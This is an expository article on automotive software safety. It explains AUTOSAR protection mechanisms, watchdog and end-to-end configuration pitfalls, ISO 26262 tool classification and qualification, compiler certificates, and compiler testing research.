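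Even a correct configuration can leave safety-related memory unprotected. In one layout that AUTOSAR illustrates, all the basic software runs in a single trusted partition, and AUTOSAR does not specify partitions between basic software modules with different ASILs. A fault in a low-ASIL communication module could then overwrite the Watchdog Manager's data. On some chips, the memory protection unit checks only accesses from its own processor core, so it does not block writes from another core or a direct memory access (DMA) controller.

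When the operating system detects a violation, it calls ProtectionHook, a function in which the supplier decides how the ECU reacts. AUTOSAR has removed the option of restarting only the faulty partition, so a team that reuses an older design may have to choose a different reaction.

### Timing protection

A task can also interfere with another one by using too much processor time. It might seem enough to check whether each task meets its deadline, but AUTOSAR explains with an example why that can blame the wrong task:

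| Task | Priority | Running time | Period and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 1 | 5 |
| B | Medium | 3 | 10 |
| C | Low | 5 | 15 |

If all three tasks are ready at time 0, C finishes at time 10, well before its deadline. Now suppose that A takes 2 units instead of 1, B takes 4 instead of 3, and B's second run starts at time 8 instead of 10. A and B still meet their deadlines, but by time 15 they have used 14 units between them, and C has had only one of the five it needs. C is the only task that misses its deadline, even though A and B caused the delay, so a system that shut down late tasks would shut down C rather than A or B.

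AUTOSAR's operating system therefore limits the causes of lateness. OsTaskExecutionBudget sets how long a task may run, and OsTaskTimeFrame sets the minimum time between two starts. Lock budgets limit how long a task may hold a shared resource or block interrupts. If task A had a budget of 1, the operating system would react as soon as A exceeded its intended time, but with a budget of 3, A could take twice that time without any reaction.

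It is easy to set a task's time budget too high by mistake. If the configuration tool expects seconds and an engineer enters 0.02 instead of 0.002, the task may run for 20 milliseconds instead of 2. Both numbers look plausible, and a task that is working properly never reaches either limit. A budget that is too small is much easier to notice, because the operating system then stops a properly working task.

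Other settings can weaken the protection indirectly. The operating system always applies timing protection to the tasks of a non-trusted OS-Application, but the supplier can leave it out for a trusted one. Marking the logging component as trusted could therefore remove both memory and timing protection. Neither protection covers "category 1" interrupts, which bypass the operating system, and AUTOSAR discourages using timing protection in systems that have them.

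The operating system can also react less severely when a task exhausts its budget. With OsTaskTimingProtectionDeferrableServer switched on, it suspends the task until something refills the budget. The supplier has to configure the refill, for example with a periodic alarm. Otherwise, the task stays suspended after its budget first runs out.

### Program-flow supervision

The Watchdog Manager's alive supervision can fail silently too. If the expected count is 10 and someone sets the minimum margin to 10, the lower limit becomes

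10 − 10 = 0

and a runnable that has stopped altogether passes every check. A range check would accept the value.

For logical supervision, the supplier describes the permitted order of checkpoints as a graph, and the Watchdog Manager compares the running program with it. The errors it can detect depend on where the developer put the checkpoints. With a single checkpoint at the start of the torque runnable, the Watchdog Manager can detect that the runnable started but not that it finished its calculation. Checkpoints at every branch would detect more errors, but AUTOSAR points out that they make the configuration large and complex, and each one is another chance for a mistake.

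Deadline supervision has two limits, WdgMDeadlineMin and WdgMDeadlineMax. AUTOSAR's documents conflict on whether it detects a program that never reaches the second checkpoint. The 2024 overview says it does not, because the check takes place only when the program reports reaching it. But according to the change history of the Watchdog Manager specification, AUTOSAR added timeout detection in November 2019, so the overview probably describes the older behavior. A supplier has to find out which version its vendor implemented, since the same two values may protect against a hang in one product and not in another.

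### End-to-end protection

A message such as the vehicle speed can go wrong on its way to the steering ECU, for instance in a gateway between two networks. In end-to-end protection, the sender adds control information that the receiver checks. AUTOSAR has several standard profiles for this. In Profile 1, the sender adds a 4-bit counter, which reveals lost and repeated messages, and an 8-bit checksum, which reveals corrupted ones. The checksum also covers a 16-bit Data ID that both sides know but the sender does not transmit. If a gateway delivers the wrong message, its Data ID differs, so the checksum should not match.

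Suppose an engineer configures a second message by copying the first one's configuration and forgets to change the Data ID. Normal traffic still works, but if the gateway ever confuses the two messages, the receiver may accept the wrong one, provided its length and counter also fit. If the sender and receiver have different Data IDs for the same message, the checksums will normally fail and someone will notice in the first network test.

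Giving each message a different Data ID is still not quite enough, because many IDs produce the same checksum for the same data. There are 65,536 possible IDs but only 256 possible checksums. According to AUTOSAR, 255 IDs can be used without such overlaps. A tool that checks only for duplicate IDs would miss different IDs that produce the same checksum.

The choice of profile matters as well. Profiles 1 and 2 have short checksums, so they are suitable for ASIL D only for messages of up to 30 and 42 bytes respectively. Profile 4 is meant for longer data and has a 32-bit checksum. AUTOSAR leaves it to the user to show that a profile detects enough errors on a particular network. The receiver's tolerance for gaps in the counter also matters, because Profile 1's counter soon returns to zero and a very high tolerance accepts almost any sequence.

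No profile adds a time stamp, so if the brake ECU puts an old speed value into a new message, the counter and checksum will still be correct. The protection only reports errors, so the steering software has to react to them. If a component ignores an error report, it will calculate the torque from a speed value that the receiver has already found to be faulty.

Responsibility for these settings is often split. AUTOSAR now prefers a method in which an "end-to-end transformer" in the RTE adds and checks the control information. The transformer's settings for messages between ECUs are in the system description, which usually comes from the carmaker, so a supplier may receive a wrong Data ID with the ECU extract. The transformer method also depends on the RTE working correctly. The older "wrapper" method could protect data even when the RTE and the communication modules were not trustworthy,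 but AUTOSAR planned to remove it in the November 2025 release. A project that changes to the transformer therefore has to include the generated RTE in its safety argument.

### Safety elements out of context

The vendor of the modules that provide these mechanisms does not develop them for a particular car, so it has no safety goals from which to derive requirements. ISO 26262 allows the vendor to assume safety goals and develop the modules as a "safety element out of context".

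*Renesas Functional Safety Support for Automotive (3)* (Guo, 2021) describes the process at Renesas, a chipmaker that also sells AUTOSAR driver modules. The vendor first writes down assumptions about how the product will be used and which safety requirements it will have to meet. It then develops the software to the ASIL those requirements call for. The integrator, here the steering supplier, checks every assumption against the actual system. If one doesn't hold, the companies have to analyse the consequences and may need to change either the software or the system's safety requirements.

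The vendor lists the assumptions in a safety manual, which Renesas calls a safety application note. Some describe the expected use, and others require work from the integrator. For example, a vendor may assume that the system protects its messages end to end, or that the integrator will complete a safety mechanism that the product only partly covers. If the steering supplier installs a communication driver whose vendor assumes end-to-end protection, but never configures that protection for the speed message, the driver's ASIL rating no longer supports the safety argument for that message. Engineers therefore need to treat the safety manual as a further source of configuration requirements, because the parameter definitions alone would not show that the protection is compulsory.

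A vendor can't test every possible configuration of its software, because even a module with only 20 on/off switches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. Part 6 offers two alternatives, which Guo explains from the vendor's side. One is to verify the software with the customer's actual values, at either the customer's site or the vendor's. The other is for the vendor to verify a range of values in advance and for the customer to then show that its own values are within that range. To cover the range, Renesas uses methods such as N-wise testing, in which the tests include every combination of values for any N parameters. With N = 2, the tests can miss an error that appears only when three parameters have particular values.

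The second way saves the customer work, but it shows only that a value is within the range the vendor tested. A minimum margin of 10 may well be within that range. The Watchdog Manager would then behave as specified and never report that the torque runnable had stopped. Only the supplier knows the runnable's period and the 150-millisecond requirement, so the supplier has to check that the value suits the steering.

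AUTOSAR's specifications don't establish which configuration settings matter for safety. AUTOSAR says it is still unresolved whether its architecture could count as a safety element out of context. The relevant safety manual is the one for the version of the vendor's product that the supplier has bought.

### Software from outside ISO 26262

Projects sometimes want to use software that wasn't developed under ISO 26262, such as an operating system from another industry. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8926, covers these cases. In the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the team classifies the software by how complex it is and how uncertain its development history is. The classification determines whether the existing procedure for qualifying software components in Part 8 applies or the team has to plan additional safety activities.

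The team has to show that functions it doesn't use cannot interfere with safety, and the draft mentions build settings as a way to exclude them. If the safety argument relies on the absence of an unused network service, the switch that leaves it out belongs on the list of safety-related settings, even though it may seem only to save memory. An engineer who later turns the service back on has to reopen the safety argument.

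## Deciding how much confidence a tool needs

The configuration editor and the code generators never run in the car, but their errors can end up in its software. If the watchdog generator writes a minimum margin of 10 where the engineer entered 1, the ECU will not detect that the torque runnable has stopped, however well the vendor developed the Watchdog Manager. Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 therefore requires a team to evaluate the software tools it relies on. The evaluation determines whether the team can use a tool as it is or must first qualify it by gathering evidence that it is fit for its intended use. The 2018 edition of Part 8 still applies, as the next edition is a draft that ISO put to a twelve-week ballot on October 14, 2026.

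*Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) states that the clause applies when a task that the standard requires depends on the tool working correctly and nobody fully checks the relevant output. An engineer could check all five watchdog values in a generated C file against the ARXML description. Few teams would do that by hand for the thousands of values in a whole ECU, so the clause normally applies to configuration generators.

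The evaluation covers only tool malfunctions. If an engineer enters 10 by mistake and the generator writes 10, the generator has worked correctly. Even the best possible classification of the generator therefore does not show that the values suit the steering.

### The evaluation step by step

The table applies the procedure to a watchdog generator, with a made-up version number and an assumed rating for error detection.

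| Step | What the team settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the use | Tool version, settings, use case, operating environment, highest ASIL | Version 4.2 with default settings, on the build server, generating C files for an ASIL D steering ECU |
| List malfunctions | How the output could be wrong | A supervision is missing, or a margin is wrong |
| Decide the tool impact (TI) | Whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected | It could, so TI2 |
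| Decide the tool error detection (TD) | How confident the team is that it would prevent or detect the malfunction | Medium confidence, so TD2 |
| Read off the tool confidence level (TCL) | Whether the tool needs qualification | TCL2, so it does |

The plan has to include the settings because they can change how well the later checks work. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) gives the example of a short C function with a loop. A single test with the input 1 runs every line of the source code. Without optimisation, it also runs every machine instruction that the compiler produces. With aggressive optimisation, the compiler adds separate instructions for larger inputs that the test never reaches. A team that switches optimisation on therefore has to reconsider how many compiler errors its tests would reveal.

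To list malfunctions, a team needs descriptions that are general enough to cover unknown bugs but specific enough to match with a check. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch (2012), in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, compare two ways of writing such a list. In the function-based way, the team goes through what the tool does internally, such as reading, transforming and writing files, and asks what could go wrong at each point. In the artifact-based way, it looks only at the tool's output and applies guide words to each part. For the watchdog's C file, the artifact-based list might begin like this:

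| Guide word | The list of supervisions | The numbers in one supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | The torque supervision is missing | The last number is missing |
| Too many | The torque supervision appears twice | There is an extra number |
| Wrong | The supervision counts another checkpoint | The minimum margin is 10 instead of 1 |

Each fault on the list may need a different check. For example, a C compiler has to report an extra value in a structure's initializer, but it replaces a missing last value with 0, often without a warning. A list with only the entry "the file is faulty" would hide that difference.

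Wildmoser and colleagues tried both approaches in a large industrial project. The function-based approach took much more effort and produced many overlapping entries, partly because outsiders seldom know how a tool works inside. It was useful mainly for tools that turned out to need qualification, since the team then knew which internal functions to examine. A vendor can also consider user mistakes. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* examines possible misuses as well as malfunctions of the company's testing tool, Reactis.

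Tool impact is usually easy to decide. A use is TI1 only if the tool can neither put a safety-related fault into the product nor cause someone to miss one. If the team can't tell, it has to choose TI2. A program that draws the ECU's tasks for a presentation would be TI1. If a reviewer uses the same drawing to check which tasks share a memory partition, the use is TI2, because the reviewer could miss an error if the drawing omits a task.

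Error detection takes more judgement. TD1 means high confidence that the team will prevent or detect a malfunction, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else, including cases in which the team doesn't know. None of these definitions contains a percentage. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 26262 - A static analysis tools perspective* discusses a coverage tool, which reports how much of the code the tests have run. In one situation, the tool omits a result from its report instead of raising an alert. The article suggests TD2 because an inexperienced user might overlook the omission.

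The team then reads the TCL from a table:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Only tools classified as TCL2 or TCL3 need qualification. The ASIL does not affect the TCL, although it does affect which qualification methods are suitable. The same generator could be TCL1 in an ASIL D project with thorough checks and TCL3 in an ASIL A project with hardly any.

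Even specialists describe the levels in opposite ways. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* (2022) and Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* call TCL1 a high level of confidence, whereas Bagnara calls it low. Siemens and Validas mean confidence that tool errors will not reach the product, while Bagnara means the confidence the team needs in the tool itself, which can be low if other checks will find its errors.

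A tool usually has several uses, and each use has several possible malfunctions. Wildmoser and colleagues combine them as follows:

- TD of a malfunction = TD of the best check for it
- TD of a use = worst TD among its malfunctions
- TCL of a tool = worst TCL among its uses

Suppose the supplier is almost certain to notice a missing supervision (TD1) but has only a medium chance of noticing a wrong margin (TD2). The generator is then TCL2, no matter how many other malfunctions the supplier would be sure to notice.

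### How NXP classified EB tresos Studio

*ISO26262 confidence in SW Tools for EB Tresos Studio* (2021), a short set of slides from NXP, evaluates a configuration tool. NXP makes chips and supplies AUTOSAR drivers for them. Elektrobit, which sells EB tresos Studio, describes it in *Classic AUTOSAR tooling* as an environment for configuring, validating and generating basic software.

NXP describes using tresos in three ways to develop ASIL D software. Its engineers configure a driver and generate the C files that contain the configuration values. They check whether the driver's parameter definitions conform to AUTOSAR's standard ones. They also convert the driver's definitions from Elektrobit's own format, .xdm, to an AUTOSAR format, .epd.

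NXP rates the tool impact as TI2, since tresos can clearly introduce errors. It rates error detection as TD1 because it tests and reviews the output. Together these ratings result in TCL1, so NXP concludes that tresos needs no qualification. The slides support TD1 with five failure modes:

| Failure of tresos | Possible effect | NXP's means of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values in the configuration files | A driver test fails | Testers notice, and the regression tests include a dedicated test |
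| Wrong values in the configuration files | The driver test passes anyway | The customer will probably notice during integration and testing, and the error requires two faults |
| Conformity check accepts a wrong definition | The wrong definition goes unnoticed | A second checker, AMDC from Vector |
| Conformity check rejects a correct definition | A false alarm | The same second checker |
| Wrong conversion from .xdm to .epd | The driver package contains a wrong definition | Problems when a tool loads the file, review of the results, and a comparison of configurations generated from both formats |

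The first and fourth rows are the least worrying. When a test fails because of a wrong value, the testers have detected the problem, even if they spend time looking for it in the driver. A false alarm about a correct definition also wastes time, but it's dangerous only if someone changes the definition in response.

The second schema checker is a good answer to the third row because another company developed it. However, both it and tresos compare the driver with AUTOSAR's standard definitions, so a mistake in those definitions could cause errors in both. Parameters that NXP added have no standard counterpart. The checkers also examine only which parameters exist and what values they allow, not whether a particular value is right.

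The comparison is probably the strongest check on the conversion in the last row, as long as the test configurations use the parameters concerned. If the .epd file has lost a parameter, a configuration generated from it should differ from one generated from the .xdm file. But if tresos generates both configurations, a bug in the generation step could affect both in the same way, so the comparison is evidence only about the conversion.

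The second row, a wrong value that passes the driver's tests, is the most important for safety, and NXP's reasoning about it is brief. NXP seems to have in mind a bug in its own configuration files that is cancelled out by a bug in tresos, so the test passes. A customer whose version of tresos lacks the bug then generates a faulty configuration and probably finds the problem during integration. Since this takes two faults at once, NXP rates the overall detection as high.

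One problem is that the argument mixes up how often an error occurs with how often someone detects it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that tresos contains a harmful bug and, independently, a 1 in 10 chance that NXP's files contain a bug that hides it. The chance of having both is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which sounds reassuring. But TD concerns the confidence of catching a malfunction that has occurred. Once tresos has the bug, the chance that it stays hidden is 1 in 10. A reliable tool may deserve credit for its reliability, but the place for that evidence is the qualification, which TCL1 allows the team to skip.

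The two faults may not be independent either. A developer who tests a driver with only one version of tresos may keep adjusting the configuration files until the test passes. If that version has a bug, the adjustments can introduce a second bug that hides it.

More importantly, a single bug in the tool can produce a wrong value that goes undetected, without any second bug, if the test suite lacks the right test. If tresos writes a minimum margin of 10 instead of 1, every test in which the torque runnable works normally will still pass. Only a test that deliberately stops the runnable would reveal the error.

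NXP also relies on its customers to find some of the errors. This can be legitimate if the safety manual specifies a check and the customers confirm that they have performed it. An expectation that integration will "likely" reveal an error is weaker, and seems closer to medium confidence (TD2) than high. A single TD2 malfunction would make the whole tool TCL2 under the rule that Wildmoser and colleagues use.

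NXP may well have more detailed evidence than the slides contain. For example, it could support TD1 by calculating the expected values independently and comparing each one with the generated C file. The slides mention tests and peer review, but they do not connect either to particular wrong values. They also do not give the tresos version, although the second row depends on a difference between versions.

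### Whose classification it is

The slides answered a question from NXP's support forum. In the thread *TCL -Tool Confidence Level*, jinjingyang, an NXP employee, explained that customers would use tresos to configure NXP's drivers and safety software in safety-related projects. They wanted to know the tool's TCL and whether a certificate existed. A colleague attached NXP's analysis and replied that the tool had a TCL of 1 and needed no qualification.

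However, that analysis covers how NXP develops its drivers, whereas the steering supplier uses tresos to generate the configuration of one ECU for one vehicle. NXP's regression tests have never run with the supplier's values, and NXP's reviewers have never seen them. The supplier can reuse the list of failure modes, but it has to find its own checks for them. It may also need to add failure modes, for instance if it relies on tresos to detect inconsistent values, which is not among the three uses that NXP evaluated.

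The contents list of ISO 26262 Part 8 shows that clause 11 has a separate requirement on the validity of a predetermined TCL. A vendor may suggest a classification, but the company that uses the tool remains responsible for it. Bagnara insists on this, and *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) adds that a qualification is tied to a specific application. Cadence, which sells chip-design tools, accordingly describes an approach that uses its customers' documents as well as its own.

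The phrase "TCL1 can be reached", which Bagnara quotes from tool advertising, is a very weak claim, because almost any tool can be TCL1 with enough checks around it. Siemens warns against statements that a tool has "achieved" a TCL, and against the idea that a TCL2 tool is better than a TCL1 tool because someone has qualified it. It advises buyers to read the reasons for the TI and TD ratings and compare them with their own process. Siemens and Bagnara's company, BUGSENG, both sell development tools and benefit when customers distrust a bare TCL1 label and pay for more evidence. Their reading of the clause is still sound, because TD depends on checks that only the user can carry out.

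### Analysing the whole tool chain

A tool's TCL depends on the checks around it, so evaluating each tool separately can be misleading. *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (2012), by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues at Validas and the chipmaker Infineon, describes a way to evaluate all the tools together. It points out that ISO 26262 is more flexible here than some other standards. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, requires qualification for a tool in the most critical class whatever checks follow it. DO-178C, for aircraft software, also classifies tools without taking later checks into account.

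The analysts model every tool, its uses, and the files it reads and writes. They then list the errors that could occur in each use and look for measures against them anywhere in the tool chain. A "check" detects an error after it has happened, while a "restriction" prevents it, for example by forbidding a function of the tool. A tool can therefore both introduce errors and detect those of other tools.

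In one of the paper's examples, a test tool compiles product code together with a test program, runs both on a circuit board and compares the results with reference values. If the compiler translates the product code wrongly, the comparison will very likely reveal it. But the same compiler also translates the test program, and an error there could make a faulty product pass its test. The paper therefore suggests repeating the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and coverage tool. It also warns that two tools may share a component, such as a commercial parser, and so make the same mistake.

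Data flow limits which checks can count. If no file passes from tool A to tool B, directly or through other tools, B cannot detect A's errors. Validas built this rule into its software for modelling tool chains, the Tool Chain Analyzer, as an automatic plausibility check. In the steering project it would separate useful checks from useless ones:

| Error | Proposed check | Can it detect the error? |
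|---|---|---|
| The configuration editor stores a margin of 10 instead of 1 | A script compares the ARXML file with the specified values | Yes |
| The generator writes 10 instead of 1 into the C file | The same script | No, because the script never reads the C file |
| The generator writes 10 instead of 1 into the C file | A script compares the C file with the ARXML file | Yes, if it reads the ARXML independently of the generator |
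| The compiler mistranslates the code that reads the margin | A test stops the torque runnable on the finished ECU | Probably |

Slotosch and colleagues applied the method to an automotive project with 37 tools and 136 uses. In the first complete model, which contained only the project's existing checks, 11 tools were rated TCL2 or TCL3. The team then added checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort. One was to log every compiler call and have someone inspect the log for wrong options. Ten of the 11 tools moved to TCL1, and the other stayed at TCL2.

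The saving in cost is less clear. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. For comparison, the authors used a default classification from the literature, which covered only 25 of the 37 tools and left 12 of them in need of qualification. They assumed ten days for each qualification:

- Default classification: 12 × 10 = 120 days
- Tool-chain analysis: 25 × 2 + 10 = 60 days

The second line counts the analysis of only 25 tools. With all 37, the total is

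37 × 2 + 10 = 84 days

and the saving falls from 60 days to 36. On the other hand, the 120 days include nothing for the 12 tools that the default method couldn't classify. The result also depends heavily on the cost of a qualification. If one takes q days, the analysis is cheaper when

74 + q < 12q

or when q is more than about 6.7 days. The authors note that qualifying a tool without a ready-made kit can take far more than ten days, which would favour the analysis. But their calculation leaves out the cost of the added checks, which the team may have to repeat for every release. They concede that a qualified tool can save work by making some of these checks unnecessary. Their figures also concern classifications and working days, so they do not reveal whether the new checks found any errors.

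Asplund, Biehl and colleagues (2012) argue in *Tool Integration, from Tool to Tool Chain with ISO 26262* that companies should ideally qualify tool chains, not individual tools. They also found that ISO 26262 needed more guidance on what such a qualification should ensure. Qualifying the tool chain is difficult in a configuration project because the editor, generators and compiler may come from different suppliers, the company may add its own scripts, and only the integrator sees how they all fit together.

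### When TD1 comes too easily

A team can skip qualification of a TI2 tool if it has "high" confidence in its checks (TD1), but not if its confidence is "medium". Siemens calls the rating subjective and thinks that a vendor of chip-design tools will find TD1 hard to justify. A project team that is short of time has a reason to rate its own checks more generously.

The usual justification, that the team tests and reviews the output, is weakest for the settings that matter most for safety. A watchdog margin or a Data ID matters only when something else fails, so thousands of ordinary functional tests may provide almost no evidence about it. Fault-injection tests may provide a good deal, even if there are only a few of them.

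A review can be equally weak. If the reviewer reads the values in the configuration editor, they cannot see whether the generator later wrote something else. If they have the C file but no list of expected values, they cannot tell whether a margin should be 1 or 10. To support TD1, the evaluation should name the file that the reviewer reads and what they compare it with.

Some planned checks are never carried out. In the project that Slotosch and colleagues analysed, the developers who used the tools reviewed the proposed checks and rejected some of them before the team calculated which tools needed qualification. Without that review, a planned inspection that nobody had time for could have lowered a tool's classification from TCL3 to TCL1.

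Even careful teams may disagree on the rating. Wildmoser and colleagues left it to later research to test whether people with different backgrounds would get the same results from their method. A team can make the rating less dependent on opinion by planting errors in the generated files and counting how many the normal checks find. Finding all of 20 planted errors is encouraging, but checks that catch only 86% of such errors would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The planted errors also have to resemble those the tool might make. If a team thinks only of missing files and misspelled names, the result will overstate how well the checks work.

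## Qualifying a conventional tool, and what its certificate covers

If the steering supplier can't justify high confidence in its checks on the watchdog generator, it has to qualify the generator. ISO 26262-8 lists four methods for this, and a team may combine them. The tool's vendor can supply much of the evidence, often as a kit with a certificate.

### The four methods

TÜV SÜD's 2013 slide set *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools* describes the evidence for each method and the difficulties that come with it.

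| Method | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Enough data on earlier use for the same purpose and under comparable conditions, an unchanged tool specification, a systematic record of known errors | Tools change often, and projects use them differently |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | An assessment of the vendor's process against a suitable national or international standard | Someone has to audit the vendor, and do so again for new versions |
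| Validation of the tool | Tests against the tool's specified requirements, an analysis of the errors found, the tool's reaction to abnormal conditions | The tests have to match the user's use cases |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | Proof that the vendor followed the relevant parts of a standard such as ISO 26262, IEC 61508 or DO-178 | No safety standard fits tool development completely |

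The slides refer to the first edition of ISO 26262, but itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, which the company last reviewed in July 2026, lists the same four methods. The recommendations depend on the tool's TCL and the project's highest ASIL. In the tables below, ++ means highly recommended and + means recommended.

For a TCL3 tool:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
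| Confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Evaluation of the development process | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

For a TCL2 tool:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from use | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the development process | ++ | ++ | ++ | + |
| Validation | + | + | + | ++ |
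| Development to a safety standard | + | + | + | ++ |

The tables for TCL2 and TCL3 differ only in the ASIL C column, which is easier to see in the compiler vendor TASKING's combined version. So the recommended methods for an ASIL D steering ECU are the same whether the team rates the generator TCL2 or TCL3.

Confidence from use, applied to a generator that has been on the market for years, assumes that earlier projects used it in the same way and that somebody would have noticed an error. Suppose both assumptions hold and 300 projects reported no error. If each project had a 1% chance of a harmful error, the probability of 300 clean projects would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But in practice, many of the 300 projects could contain a minimum margin of 10 instead of 1 without anyone knowing. Even a crash can go unreported for a long time. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing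 Mutators* (2025) describes a crash bug in GCC, a widely used free compiler, that had been present for over three years.

Validation provides evidence about the output. For the watchdog generator, the supplier could require that every alive supervision in the ARXML file produce exactly one entry in the C file, with the same five settings. The tests would cover the limits of each range, such as expected counts of 0 and 65,535, and the combinations that the project uses, such as several watchdog modes. They would also include faulty input, such as a missing checkpoint reference, to expose a template like the one in Sreeram's thesis, which outputs a 0 in its place.

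Bagnara adds that validation must take place in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration used in production. This is demanding for a C compiler, because the 1999 C standard leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define. Even with only two choices for each, there are 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, possible dialects of C, and a compiler's options can switch between many of them.

The other two methods concern how the vendor works. An auditor may find that the vendor reviews its code, tracks its bugs and tests every release. These practices make errors less likely, but they can't show that the generator translates a particular watchdog configuration correctly. Development to a safety standard was also rare when TÜV SÜD wrote its slides, and no vendor had yet developed an automotive tool in full compliance with ISO 26262.

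### What a qualification kit contains

Few users can audit a vendor or write thousands of tests, so many vendors offer a qualification kit. The contents and names vary, but a complete one would have roughly these parts:

| Part | Content | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Classification report | Use cases, possible malfunctions, suggested TI, TD and TCL | Compare them with its own use and its own checks |
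| Safety manual | Permitted uses, restrictions, checks that the vendor expects | Follow it and keep evidence of doing so |
| Validation suite | Tests with expected results, and programs that run them | Run it in the production environment and add missing cases |
| Known-defect list | Errors in a given version, when they occur, how to avoid them | Check whether the project is affected, and watch for updates |
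| Qualification report | Methods, results and remaining restrictions | Complete it for the project and have someone independent review it |

Hitex's *TESSY Tool Qualification* lists a TÜV SÜD certificate for the testing tool TESSY, the report on that certificate, a Tool Qualification Information document, and a Tool Qualification Package. MathWorks' *Qualify Code Generator Using IEC Cert Kit* describes use cases, measures against errors, test suites, and a function that traces each part of a model to the generated code. The kit's covered uses include generating ARXML and C files for AUTOSAR application components. The watchdog configuration belongs to the basic software, so the steering supplier would need separate evidence for its watchdog generator.

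Bagnara expects a test suite to contain thousands of tests for a tool that checks the MISRA C coding rules and tens of thousands for a compiler. He also wants the test programs in source form, so that users can inspect them and repeat any test without the kit, and he considers a missing safety manual a bad sign. He estimates that a well-made kit reduces the work of qualification by a factor of 10 to 100. *Compiler Testing* (2018) points out that no finite set of tests, however large, can guarantee that a compiler is correct.

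According to Lauterbach's brochure *ISO 26262 Tool Qualification Support-Kit*, customers can complete the qualification of its debugging tool only in their own project environment, because that environment usually differs from the vendor's. They can adapt the kit's tests and documents instead of writing them from scratch.

A certificate supplied with a qualification kit may not cover the tool itself. For example, TÜV SÜD has certified Validas's process for developing qualification kits. This is a reason to expect careful work from Validas, but a buyer still needs evidence about the tool a particular kit covers.

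### Reading a compiler's certificate

TÜV NORD's publicly available *Certificate TASKING SmartCode v10.4r1* (2026) covers tools that compile and link software for Infineon's AURIX family of automotive microcontrollers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level under ISO 26262-8:2018, clause 11 | ASIL D, TCL3 |
| Tools | C and C++ compilers, assembler, linker and archiver, in one set for TriCore and another for ARC/PPU |
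| Versions | v10.4r1, build 25100274 or higher |
| Validity | January 19, 2026 to January 18, 2031 |
| Object of the examination | The sample that the manufacturer submitted |
| Duty of the holder | Inform TÜV NORD immediately of any change to the product |

The entry "TCL3" means that the evidence is sufficient for a project whose own analysis results in that level.

The certificate refers to a test report by number, but does not list the compiler options that TÜV NORD examined, the known defects or the qualification methods. The steering supplier would need that report and the safety manual to find out whether the evidence covers its optimisation settings.

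The range of covered versions is also somewhat open-ended. TÜV NORD limits the assessment to the listed versions, but the words "or higher" and a reference to patch releases extend it to builds that did not exist when the assessment was done. When the product changes, TÜV NORD decides whether it can supplement the certificate or has to certify the product again. A supplier that installs a patch should ask TASKING what TÜV NORD decided about it.

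TÜV NORD also warns against drawing general conclusions about series production from the sample. The wording seems to come from certificates for physical goods, whose quality can vary from one item to the next. Copies of a software build are identical, so for a compiler the warning matters mainly for later builds.

*Tracking List* (Willemeit, 2026), a separate TÜV NORD document, records the certified builds of another TASKING compiler. It gives the test period as February to April 2024, but the assessment report it cites dates from March 2026. Someone may have copied the test dates from an older document, but a customer would do well to ask which build the laboratory tested.

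Some certificates contain explicit conditions. CodeSecure's *CodeSonar Static Analysis Tool* (2023), a certificate for a program that searches source code for defects, covers ASIL D at TCL3 only if the user observes the constraints and assumptions in the user and safety manuals.

For code generators, the conditions can include testing the output. According to MathWorks, TÜV SÜD's qualification of the MathWorks code generator is based on a verification workflow that supports back-to-back tests, in which engineers run the model and the generated code with the same inputs and compare the results. dSPACE's *More Information about TargetLink* reports that TÜV SÜD examined how dSPACE develops and modifies its code generator, how it handles problems, and whether the generator is fit for its purpose. TÜV SÜD also approved a reference workflow for users. A supplier that uses either generator without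 its workflow is using only part of what TÜV SÜD assessed.

News about certificates can leave such conditions out. Elektroniknet's June 2026 article *Erweitertes TÜV-Zertifikat für Code-Coverage-Analyser* reports that a TÜV certificate allows the use of a coverage tool "without further qualification measures" (in translation). TÜV SÜD's slides, however, limit a certificate to the certified versions and require users to follow the manual, show that they do so, and classify any use the manual does not list.

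Bagnara dismisses all talk of "certified tools" as a marketing hoax, because users can qualify a tool only for their own use. That seems too harsh, since certification auditors have examined the vendor's development process, which most customers never see. But his advice to read the full report behind a certificate is sound.

### Defects in compilers

Some compiler bugs crash the compiler, which stops the build. A miscompilation is more dangerous because the compiler produces wrong code without warning. Researchers look for both with fuzzing, in which a program generates many test inputs.

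The best-known early results are in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years with a generator of random C programs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Current compiler versions still have bugs.

*FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract troublesome program features from old bug reports and combine them into new test programs. In a 72-hour run on GCC and LLVM, another widely used family of compilers, it found 122 bugs, of which developers have confirmed 106. Only 48 of the 122 came from programs that compile and could plausibly occur in practice. The tool also detects only crashes, so it would miss a miscompilation.

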